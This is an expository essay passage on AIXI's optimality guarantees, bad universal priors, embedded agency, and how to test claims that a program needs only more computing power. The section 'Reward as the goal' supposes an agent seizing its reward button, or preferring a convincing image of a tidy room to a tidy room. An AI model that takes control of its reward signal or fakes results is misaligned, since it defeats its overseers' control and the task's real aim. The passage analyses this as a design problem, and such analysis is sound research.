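The alternating "max" and Σ compute values backward from the end, as in Shannon's method for chess. Shannon's method assumes the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the player, whereas AIXI takes a weighted average over all the replies that its programs allow.

Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit the past. One program is 10 bits long, and in the environment it describes, going left earns a reward of 0.5 and going right earns 0.2. The other is 12 bits long, and in its environment left earns 0 and right earns 1. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. Left has an expected reward of 0.40 and right 0.36, so AIXI goes left. If the longer program had been 11 bits long, its weight would have been 1/3. Left would then be worth 0.33 and right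 0.47, so AIXI would go right. A program's length depends on the programming language, so a choice of language that changes one program's length by a single bit can change what AIXI does.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Marcus Hutter calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his) and says it is more a definition than an algorithm. AIXI does well on two of the three conditions for a conceptual solution. Its goal is exact, and the argument that it reaches that goal is almost immediate, because the formula chooses whatever scores highest. It is weak on the third condition, the steps, because no ordinary computer can finish them.

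### What "optimal" means for AIXI

Hutter says AIXI is optimal in several senses, but these are not equally informative. It is Bayes-optimal, meaning no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over environments with AIXI's own weights. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he acknowledges that AIXI may be optimal in this sense "by construction".

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a Pareto optimal agent can still be a terrible driver. An agent that starts with knowledge of the Earth can do much better here than AIXI, as long as it does worse in some other environment, and you wouldn't want AIXI to drive your car while it was still learning about roads.

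*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that Pareto optimality is a weak property, because every policy has it. For example, if a rival policy does better in some environment than a policy that always does nothing, the rival must act after some history. Another environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing at that point, and 0 forever if it does anything else. The rival does worse there, so it isn't at least as good in every environment. The same construction works for any other policy.

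A variant of AIXI is "self-optimizing". *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) explains that its average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. This guarantee holds only for collections of environments in which some single agent can achieve it, and the collection of all computable environments isn't one of them. For example, in one environment the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever, and in another the doors are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in may choose the wrong door, and no amount of computation afterwards can make up for that.

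### Weights that keep AIXI on a poor policy

These results leave Bayes-optimality as the main guarantee, and it depends on the weights. For predictors, changing the universal machine adds only a limited number of bits to the error bound. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.02 per pull and the right gives 1, but the agent doesn't know this. We choose a universal machine that assigns a large weight to a "dogmatic" environment. This environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent pulls only the left lever. If the agent ever pulls the right lever, the reward is 0 forever.

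With the numbers from Leike and Hutter's proof for a threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic environment has about 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture about 1%. The agent expects at most 0.0099 a turn from pulling the right lever, because it assigns a 99% chance to getting nothing ever again if it does. It will keep pulling the left lever as long as it expects more than 0.01 a turn from that one. Its observations can't change the two weights, because the dogmatic environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions until the agent pulls the right lever. An agent that follows AIXI's formula perfectly therefore never finds out that it could earn fifty times as much.

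The machine needed for this is not very unusual by the standard measure. Leike and Hutter calculate that it can run the ordinary machine's programs with only 7 extra bits. A predictor that switched to it would lose about 7 bits over its whole life, but the agent can lose 98% of its reward forever. This is because a predictor can correct its mistakes by seeing the next bit whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

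Leike and Hutter also show that, on a task that gives a reward of 1 for every correctly predicted bit, some weights make AIXI stick to a method that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. If AIXI counts rewards over only a fixed number of steps, another choice of universal machine makes it indifferent between all policies. That machine reads the beginning of each program as a list of actions to swap, and every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so every action has the same expected reward.

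These results also affect the Legg and Hutter measure of intelligence. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test and the agent use the same universal machine, but it can score almost as low as any agent could if they use different ones. With some universal machines, a program that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, which seems a reason not to choose them, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried weighting each machine by how easily the others could simulate it, and found that the weights do not converge. We could require a short translator to and from some trusted machine, but somebody would still have to choose that machine.

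Another response is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed a version called BayesExp that sometimes tries actions just to learn about them. Its average performance approaches the best available from its current situation, whichever universal machine is chosen. But its exploration includes actions that it predicts will probably be disastrous. The guarantee holds even if the agent falls into a trap, because its performance is then compared only with the best it could do from inside the trap.

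AIXI still has one substantial guarantee whichever machine is used. Its estimate of how much reward its own policy will bring converges to the truth. In our example, it learns exactly how much reward the left lever gives. AIXI also does well in some environments because no mistake there is permanent and the agent cares about an ever longer future.

Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI could learn any learnable task. The lever example is a counterexample unless we restrict which machine AIXI uses. I would be surprised if AIXI did badly at most ordinary tasks with a plain programming language as its machine and plenty of data, but no one has proved that it would do well.

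### An agent outside its world

AIXI's formula also doesn't account for a robot that drops an anvil on its own head, because it treats the agent as separate from its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares the agent to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but is outside the game, so nothing in the game can modify the player.

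The convergence theorem also may not apply to a world that contains another AIXI. AIXI's mixture includes only environments that a program can calculate or approximate from below. Because AIXI is uncomputable, a world that contains one needn't be in the mixture.

One possible repair is to have the mixture predict the agent's actions and everything else as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI. They consider an environment where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action, and show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never settles on this simple rule. Ordinary AIXI avoids this failure because its mixture treats the actions as given and predicts only the environment's response.

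The common opinion that joint AIXI fails as a repair is still partly a conjecture. The proof uses uncomputable action sequences picked to make the mixture fail, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. In deterministic environments, the failure also disappears if we rescale the mixture's probabilities to add up to 1. They can add up to less because some programs stop producing output.

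Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of a method based on reflective oracles, which researchers at MIRI helped develop. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. It answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. The oracle allows the mixture to include worlds that contain agents like AIXI. An ordinary computer can approach one such oracle in the limit. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how the agent would deal with improving itself.

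*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work at Google. Its agents predict whole universes, including their own behaviour and that of other agents. This affects how they deal with copies of themselves. Suppose two copies each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other does. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

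Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is rational. Meulemans and colleagues defend it and connect it to Solomonoff's weights. A program for a universe with two similar agents can describe one agent and reuse that description, so it is shorter than a program for a universe with two unrelated agents. Because shorter programs get more weight, the mixture gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble each other.

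Their main results require a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's mixture must include the universe the agent is in. They use reflective oracles to construct a mixture that has this property and still covers every computable universe. This is a good reply to the claim that AIXI's separation from the world can't be fixed. But the new agent is still an ideal and, like AIXI, needs more computing power than any real agent has.

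### Reward as the goal

AIXI chooses actions to maximize the total of the numbers it receives through its reward input. Suppose an engineer presses a button to reward the agent for tidying a room. The agent would receive high numbers if it tidied the room, but also if it took the button. AIXI's programs would include descriptions of the wiring, and the formula selects whichever plan brings the larger total. Soares made his box indestructible to avoid the same problem.

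In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter show that AIXI doesn't need a reward input. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, which gives a value to each possible history of actions and observations. They require this function to be continuous so that an optimal policy exists. Roughly, this means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its value to any desired precision.

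A continuous function rules out cases where no policy is best. For example, suppose that pressing a button for the first time at step *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, and never pressing it is worth 0. Waiting one more step before pressing is always better, but waiting forever is worth nothing, so there is no best policy.

Without a reward input, the agent no longer gains by seizing the button. But its utility function still applies to observations, so it may get as much utility from a convincing picture of a tidy room as from a tidy room. Someone also has to write the function. For the diamond machine, that would mean specifying which camera images and sensor readings show real diamond, which is the original difficulty.

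### Whether the theory is a useful ideal for machine learning

Solomonoff suggested that his method could be a "gold standard" for systems that learn. Nobody can reach it, but researchers could measure progress by how close they get. Genewein and colleagues similarly use AIXI as an upper limit. On this view, machine learning might have been gradually approaching the ideal throughout its history.

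Sterkenburg argues that this description is empty. Any learning method that runs on a computer counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's method if we choose a suitable universal machine and limit on computing steps. A neural network would qualify, but so would our mixture of three predictors, or a program that always gives 1 a probability of 90%. Saying that the field is approximating Solomonoff induction therefore doesn't distinguish progress from failure.

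He finds the advice to approximate the ideal equally weak. The ideal has infinitely many versions, one for each universal machine, and the theorems support them all equally, so they give us no reason to expect one approximation to work better than another on next year's data. Every approximation also lacks the property that made the ideal attractive, since Putnam's argument applies to any method we can run. He says this leaves roughly the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether that required so much mathematics.

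Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory justifies Occam's razor, though many people value it because it seems to. The convergence theorem holds because every hypothesis has a weight above zero, and it would still hold if we gave more weight to a million complicated hypotheses than to the simple ones. Mathematicians can also define exactly the same family of predictors without starting from program length. And we can describe any predictor as preferring "simple" sequences if we choose a code that gives short names to the sequences to which it assigns high probability.

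Sterkenburg's test case is a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues on deep neural networks. They set a network's weights at random many times and recorded which rule the network followed each time. Rules that a standard compression method could describe briefly turned up far more often than complicated ones. This may help explain why trained networks do well on new data, and the paper suggests a connection with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks the connection adds little, because compression methods differ and we need to know why this particular preference suits the data we have.

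I think he is right that "it approximates Solomonoff induction" explains very little about a successful program, but he is too quick to suggest that little is left without universality. The two-line proof works for any collection of predictors, including small ones. If a weather service gives equal weights to 1,000 forecasting programs, the mixture will lose at most 10 bits more than the best of them, even if nobody knows which one is best. A real computer can run this mixture today. The guarantee is modest because it depends on having a good program among the thousand, and Solomonoff induction avoids that dependence only by including every possible program.

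### What is proved, assumed and hoped

Mathematicians have proved that:

- on any sequence, a mixture's extra log loss relative to one of its predictors is at most minus the logarithm of that predictor's weight;
- Solomonoff's predictions converge to the true probabilities if a computable process produces the data;
- no computable predictor does well on every computable sequence;
- AIXI has the highest expected reward according to its own weights, and learns how much reward its own policy brings;
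- some universal machines make AIXI keep to a poor policy.

To get from these theorems to the claim that AIXI would be intelligent, we have to assume that:

- the agent can complete a calculation that no ordinary computer can finish;
- somebody has chosen a universal machine that doesn't produce bad weights;
- the agent's world is in its mixture, and can't alter the agent;
- high reward means that the agent has done what we wanted.

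Researchers hope, without proof, that:

- some universal machine is natural enough to settle the choice of weights;
- AIXI would learn most ordinary tasks if it used a plain programming language;
- the new theories of embedded agents will carry over to agents with limited computing power;
- getting closer to the ideal is a good way to design or understand real learning systems.

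## How a claim about more computing power becomes testable

Nobody will ever run AIXI, but many people who say their program needs only more computing power have already run it at a small size. They can therefore measure how much it has improved with extra computing power so far. They can then state how much the program improves each time its computing power grows by a given factor, rather than claim that some amount would be enough. Anyone can test this rate of improvement by increasing the computing power again.

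### Two kinds of curve

Suppose a program tries every combination of *n* switches, which takes 2ⁿ steps. On a computer a million times faster, it can handle about 20 more switches in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If it could handle 40 switches before, it can now handle about 60.

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word of a text, and log loss measures how badly it predicts. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because nobody can foresee every word a writer will choose. Suppose the excess above that minimum is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05. Then a million times more computing power multiplies the excess by 1,000,000^(−0.05), which is about a half.

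| Increase in computing power | Switches added | Excess loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 | 89% |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 71% |
| 1 million times | 20 | 50% |
| 1 trillion times | 40 | 25% |

Either curve can be tested, whether or not the improvement it predicts is useful. An engineer may need only five more switches, and halving the excess loss may or may not produce a model that anyone finds more useful. But if ten times more computing power cuts the excess loss by 3% instead of the predicted 11%, the stated curve is wrong, and finding this out takes ten times the computing power rather than a million times.

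A curve also shows how much computing power a goal would require, which gives a proponent who had said only "enough" a specific figure to defend. On the second curve, cutting the excess loss to a tenth takes 10²⁰ times more computing power. At the fourfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues report for the largest training runs, that increase would take about 33 years.

### Measuring, predicting and checking

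Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, work through the whole procedure with small language models. They describe the loss with a formula that is common in the field:

> loss = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and d is the amount of training data. The unavoidable loss is ε, and the other Greek letters are constants that the researchers fit to their measurements. A fitted curve of this kind is called a scaling law.

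The team fitted the law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked it on models with 67 million and 134 million, and tested it on models with 268 million. With careful preparation, the prediction was accurate. The test models had about eight times as many parameters as the largest models in the fit, and because the amount of data grew in proportion, each took roughly 60 times as much computing power to train.

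The preparation was mostly tuning. Before training a network, someone has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. When the team tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 16 they couldn't fit one reliably, with 64 the law appeared but predicted poorly, and with 256 it predicted well.

Small networks need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries have about a 28% chance of including a good setting for the smaller network and a 73% chance for the larger one. A researcher who made only four tries could not separate bad luck from the effect of size, and might conclude that there was no law.

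This is Duhem's problem again, because the test depends on the tuning as well as on the law. Here the excuse "we didn't tune it properly" turned out to be true, and the team showed this by tuning properly. That was practical because small runs take little compute. The team estimated that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million parameters.

### Old programs on new computers

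Another way to test the effect of computing power is to run an old program on a computer much faster than any available when it was written. For example, if someone claimed in 2000 that a program just needed a much faster machine, we can now test that claim.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* with programs for the satisfiability problem, or SAT. These programs take a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and determine whether any combination of values makes the formula true. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps for *n* variables, but when an attempt fails, good solvers record why and skip many combinations that would fail for the same reason.

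The researchers took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They ran all six on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III and on a 2019 computer with a Xeon. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the range of problems solved, with the average in brackets.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Older solvers | 37 to 73 (53) | 71 to 93 (80) |
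| Newer solvers | 77 to 106 (94) | 188 to 195 (191) |

On hardware twenty years newer, the older solvers solved 27 more problems on average. On the old hardware, the newer solvers solved 41 more than the older ones. Both changes together added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains, because the newer solvers made much better use of the faster machine.

Two of the old programs gained very different amounts from faster hardware, which the averages don't show. Over twenty years of hardware progress, Siege went from solving 37 problems to 93, while Grasp went from 73 to 76. On the old computer, Grasp had seemed the better choice for anyone expecting faster machines, but a result at one speed doesn't show how much a program will improve at higher speeds.

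Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware. But the newer algorithms' lead is small. If a problem counts as solved when any solver in the group solved it, the older solvers on the new machine and the newer solvers on the old machine each solve 124 problems. The problem set may also favour the newer solvers, because solver designers had widely used it for tuning. The winner of a 2019 competition did worse on the 1999 machine than its two contemporaries, perhaps because its programmers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

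Chess allows a similar comparison, because the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 379 points higher should score about 90%. The forum post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that gap, from one independent rating list, between the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program. A good home computer became about eight times faster at running Stockfish in those years. With eight times the computing power, the old version closed 189 points of the gap, so it would still score only about 25% against the new one. It needed about 32 times its original computing power to draw level.

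On that list, hardware accounts for half of the improvement. On the Stockfish team's ratings, which put the gap at 631 points, hardware accounts for 30%. The experiment used only very fast games, and longer ones might give a different figure.

The writer also tried Rebel, a strong program from the 1990s, which lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish even on a modern computer. This shows that Rebel is much worse, but not how much worse or how much computing power it would need to match Stockfish. McCarthy complained in 1956 that his exhaustive machines had no concept of partial success. A test of computing power has the same weakness if the program fails every time, so the experimenter has to find an easier opponent or task on which some attempts succeed.

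The same writer reversed the experiment by slowing down a modern program. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Stockfish 8, from 2016, would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer. In a later post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the writer used better measurements of old processors and moved the date to about 1997, when IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov. For chess, these estimates give some support to McCarthy's opinion that the old computers were fast enough. But faster computers helped Stockfish's developers find the program, because they test changes by playing thousands of quick games, which nobody could have done on a 1997 desktop.

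### Recurrent networks and transformers

In the SAT experiment, new hardware helped new algorithms more than old ones. Researchers can measure the same pattern more precisely in language models by fitting a curve to each design.

Until 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs ("long short-term memory" networks), a kind of recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Transformers, which replaced them, can refer back to each earlier word directly. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that the loss of language models fell predictably as computing power grew over many orders of magnitude. This made such relationships, called scaling laws, the standard tool for planning larger models.

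In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and modern transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters on the same web text. They fitted a power law to the excess loss of each design and found an exponent of −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the transformer.

The small difference between these numbers implies a large difference in computing power. To halve its excess loss, the transformer needs about 1,700 times more computing power and the LSTM about 31,000 times more, so the gap between them widens as the target loss gets lower. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the amounts of computing power people were using in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

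By contrast, most of the improvements to transformers after 2017 hardly changed the exponent. A transformer without four of them had an exponent of −0.089. Such improvements are equivalent to multiplying computing power by roughly the same factor on a computer of any size, whereas the benefit of a better exponent grows with the size of the computer.

The two fitted curves also show what is wrong with the phrase "given unlimited computing power". Both fall towards the same unavoidable loss, so the LSTM and the transformer would perform equally well with unlimited computing power. The choice between them still matters at every size anyone could build, and matters more each year, but a claim about unlimited computing power leaves out the information a builder needs to make that choice.

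The LSTM curve might improve with more effort. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes, and they note that researchers have spent years on scaling transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Small networks can need a lot of tuning, so some of the difference between the two may come from settings that nobody has tried. But the team also tested a second layer, which made the LSTM worse, and their exponent for transformers is close to another group's result.

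### A small version of AIXI

AIXI's performance can't be plotted against computing power, because no computer can run even one step of it exactly. In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Joel Veness and colleagues describe a program they built that keeps AIXI's general plan but replaces the two parts that are impossible to run exactly.

The agent in "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" uses a mixture of prediction trees in place of AIXI's mixture of all programs. Each tree predicts the next bit of input from some of the most recent bits, up to a fixed number. Instead of considering every possible future, as AIXI does, the agent samples a limited number and takes more samples for actions that look promising. Such random sampling is called a Monte Carlo method.

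The program received no rules for any of its games. In one of them, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points and opening the other earns 10. The player can also listen, which deducts 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5). If a second listen gives the same result, the chance of being right rises to 97% and opening the door earns about 6.7 points on average. A good player therefore listens more than once, and the program had to learn this from its rewards.

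It came close to the best possible play on this game and seven others. The table shows what it needed for four of these games on a 2009 workstation.

| Game | Turns of experience | Futures sampled per move | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
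| Poker with three cards | 5 million | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

The hardest test was a version of the arcade game Pacman in which the player can't see the maze and gets only hints about nearby walls, food and ghosts. The program learned to avoid walls, look for food and flee from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are worth chasing. Its designers measured how its score changed with more experience and with more sampled futures per move. The score rose with both, which they took as a reason for optimism about larger computers.

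These are good results for a program that started with no knowledge of the games, and it matched or beat two rival learning programs on every test where they could be compared. They are evidence about the two replacements, the prediction trees and the sampling, much more than about AIXI itself. AIXI's high expected reward by its own weights follows from its definition, so success at noughts and crosses couldn't make that more certain. If the program had failed, people would have blamed the trees or the sampling.

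Even that evidence is uneven. The designers also tried a much simpler planner, which samples futures without building up a plan over several moves. It did about as well on most of the games and was clearly worse mainly on a longer version of the tiger game. The designers suggest that in such small games, an accurate model matters more than planning ahead. The tests therefore required rather little planning, which is the half of the program that more computing power helps most directly.

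More computing power wouldn't turn the program into AIXI either. Sampling more futures brings it closer to the best plan according to its model, but the model is still a mixture of prediction trees with a limited memory. In Pacman, that memory held 96 bits and each turn takes up 26, so the program predicted the next event from less than the last four turns. A faster computer could handle a longer memory, but each extra bit can double the number of situations the program needs examples of. The computer could supply those examples for a simulated game by playing more, but not for a robot in a kitchen. The designers thought it unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound.

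*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) later changed the model by letting the trees refer to logical statements about the past as well as to recent bits, so that people can build in background knowledge more easily. The change may well be a good idea, but the result is a different algorithm with its own curve.

### A planet or a galaxy

Someone in an online argument described the program that Veness and colleagues built as a working but inefficient general AI, of less than human ability, that they could download. They wrote that it would need only "an entire planet's worth of computing power" to become superhuman. Another participant told them to calculate how many galaxies' worth it would need.

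The reply was sarcastic, but the request in it was the right one. A planet is a definite amount of matter, so the claim is more specific than "enough", but nothing in the argument connected it to a measurement. The Pacman scores can't provide that connection, because they measure how well the program plays Pacman with four turns of memory. If the memory limit is what keeps the program from doing anything harder, no amount of computing power will be enough.

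The critic also offered a parody, in which a programmer writes a loop that runs through every possible brain and then announces that bringing back all the dead is a matter of engineering. The loop is easy to write, but it has no way to recognise the right brain. The comparison is unfair to AIXI, which does test its candidates by discarding every program that fails to match past observations, but it is fairer as a reply to the word "just".

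When pressed further, the defender said that the engineering would take years or decades and would require new kinds of learning program. That is a reasonable forecast, but in making it the defender gave up the original claim, in which the program stayed the same and only the computer became more powerful. The defender's remaining argument was that turning "general intelligence" into "predict well and choose the best action" is real progress, because people can measure how well a program predicts. That is correct, and language models are the most successful example of such progress so far.

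### Curves that bend

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports how much playing strength a slowed-down Stockfish 8 lost each time its computing power was halved. The loss per halving changed greatly over the series, as the selected figures in the table show.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost by halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 14 |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 35 |
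| 273,000 | 3030 | 53 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 335 |

Across the slowest four versions, the rating rose by about 271 points per doubling. Nine more doublings at that rate would have given a rating of about 5155, but the actual rating was 3302. A doubling at the slow end lets the faster version score about 87% against the slower one, compared with only about 52% at the fast end.

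Readers of the post disagreed about what causes the flattening. One suspected that practitioners tend to mistake a steady logarithmic or power-law curve for one that has stopped rising. The curve for Houdini 3 flattened at about four million positions per move, compared with one million for Stockfish 8, so the point of flattening depends partly on the program. Playing strength in chess also has a limit, because no amount of computing can improve on perfect play.

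Even without a bend, small errors in a fitted curve grow as it is extrapolated further. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to several separate samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the measurements but diverged farther away, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the unavoidable loss. That estimate hardly matters at small sizes, where most of the loss is excess, but at large enough sizes almost all the remaining loss is unavoidable.

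The same problem affected their comparison of two versions of the transformer, which differ in where they place normalisation, a step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range. If each version is assumed to have its own unavoidable loss, the curves predict that the version that is worse at every tested size will eventually win, but if both are assumed to have the same unavoidable loss, it never does. Both predictions use the same runs and differ only in that assumption. The team preferred the version that was better at the tested sizes and easier to tune.

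Gundlach and colleagues give the clearest figures for how uncertainty grows when curves are extended far beyond the measurements. They estimated how much all the improvements since the LSTM were worth at the scale of 2023, about 10²² operations, by extending curves measured at around 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷. They got a factor of 3,360. If the difference between the two exponents is up to a quarter smaller or larger, and the curves still pass through the measured results at 10¹⁶, the factor could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The transformer helped a great deal even at the low end of that range, but the specific figure of 3,360 is unreliable.

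Relying on an inaccurate curve can also be expensive. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 law implied that developers with more computing power should increase parameters much faster than data. Developers who followed it trained very large models on too little text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to choices that distort results for small models, such as how to count parameters and how quickly to raise the learning rate at the start of training. The two rules perform similarly at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, so researchers discovered the error only by training larger models.

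### Lower loss and new abilities

A scaling law for loss predicts how well a model will guess the next word, but people usually want to know what the model will be able to do. Loss may not track a particular ability because it is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one word in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on each of those words is 10 bits. Learning arithmetic perfectly would lower its average loss by only 0.001 bits a word, which would be easy to miss on a graph. The model could lower its loss by much more than that by learning common phrases, without getting any more sums right.

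*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) used another group's published results to examine how performance on 46 standard tests changed with loss. On 18 of the tests (39%), performance improved smoothly enough to predict. On the others, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly after a long flat stretch, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

The pattern also depended on how researchers ran the test. On a set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a predictable curve in another's, where the questions had a different number of possible answers. On some tests, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. These results come from two sets of published experiments, and better methods of measurement may make more tasks predictable, according to the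 study. Until then, a proponent has to show a predictable curve for the particular ability being claimed.

Models trained on the same data tend to have equal abilities when they have equal loss, even if they differ in size and design. Lourie and colleagues relied on this finding in their 2026 experiments and confirmed it on a few easy tests. A design with a better loss curve will therefore need less computing power to reach any given ability. But we can't use the finding to predict which abilities a model will have at a loss nobody has reached yet, and it no longer applies if the larger model learns from different data, as larger models usually do.

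### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known general claim about computing power in AI comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. Sutton argues that general methods that can use ever more computing power, above all search and learning, have in the long run beaten methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a subject. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because researchers had spent years on the knowledge-based methods.

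Unlike the claim about Ashley's semantic network, this one generalises from programs that people ran at several sizes and compared with rivals they also ran, so evidence can count for or against it. Some evidence supports it. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examines chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and finds that computing power accounts for half or more of the improvement in each. That share is larger because it includes the changes to algorithms that were needed to use the extra power.

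Results from chess and SAT solving contradict a stronger version of the lesson, in which computing power matters by orders of magnitude and clever algorithms by a factor of two or less. *Measuring hardware overhang* summarises Sutton this way. The later comparison of Stockfish versions found that eight years of better programming were worth a factor of 32, and newer SAT solvers brought larger gains than twenty years of hardware improvements.

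The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton the same month in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved rather than disappeared. For example, image recognition networks work well partly because their designers built in the knowledge that an object is the same object wherever it appears in an image. The transformer is evidence for both views. It is a general method that benefits from more computing power, as Sutton would predict, but people had to invent it, and an LSTM does worse with the same computing power.

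The LSTM results also suggest there may be no single answer to how much of the progress came from computing power. Gundlach and colleagues measured the same series of increasingly large transformers against two starting points. The algorithm seemed to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it stayed twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that measure the yearly progress was zero. Most of the apparent progress came from using one good algorithm on ever larger computers.

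The methods in Sutton's examples succeeded because they kept improving at a useful rate as computers became more powerful, and people found out which methods did this by running them. His lesson is sometimes used to defend programs that have no results, on the grounds that computing power always wins. But a method can be general and able to use any amount of computing power without being competitive. Sorting a list by trying every order is one such method, and it has never beaten merge sort.

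## Evaluating a claim step by step

Sutton's lesson is a generalisation about many methods, and someone who has to judge a single program needs narrower questions. These seven cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Is every step specified?
2. What result is claimed?
3. How much computing power does the program need, and at which level, from the next data centre up to a hypercomputer?
4. What else does it need, such as data, knowledge, a simulated world or a goal?
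5. Is there a proof for the claim, or against it?
6. What does the claim predict at sizes that people can run?
7. What finding would make its proponent give it up?

No author has proposed these questions as a set or in this order. The question of whether we could write out every step is Yudkowsky's test, and the question about an exact result goes back at least to McCarthy's 1956 definition of a well-defined problem. The levels of computing power extend gjm's stages. The question about proof comes from Blaine's reply to Ashley, and the questions about predictions and about giving up come from Popper and Lakatos. The question about other needs is new in this form, though McCarthy worried about knowledge and Soares about goals. The order matters because a vague answer to one of the first four questions usually makes the last three impossible to answer.

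### Simulated evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, so perhaps a large enough computer could do the same by simulating natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the argument in three premises: evolution produced human intelligence, it didn't need extraordinary luck to do so, and computers will soon be able to repeat the relevant part of evolution's search.

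They estimate the computing power needed by counting neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. They multiply this by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Simulating one neuron takes from about one operation a second in a very abstract model to about 10¹⁰ in a very detailed one. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to simulate it a billion times faster than it happened. They give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, but multiplying their figures gives a low end of about 10³⁴. With that low end, the total for the year is between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 4 × 10⁵¹ operations.

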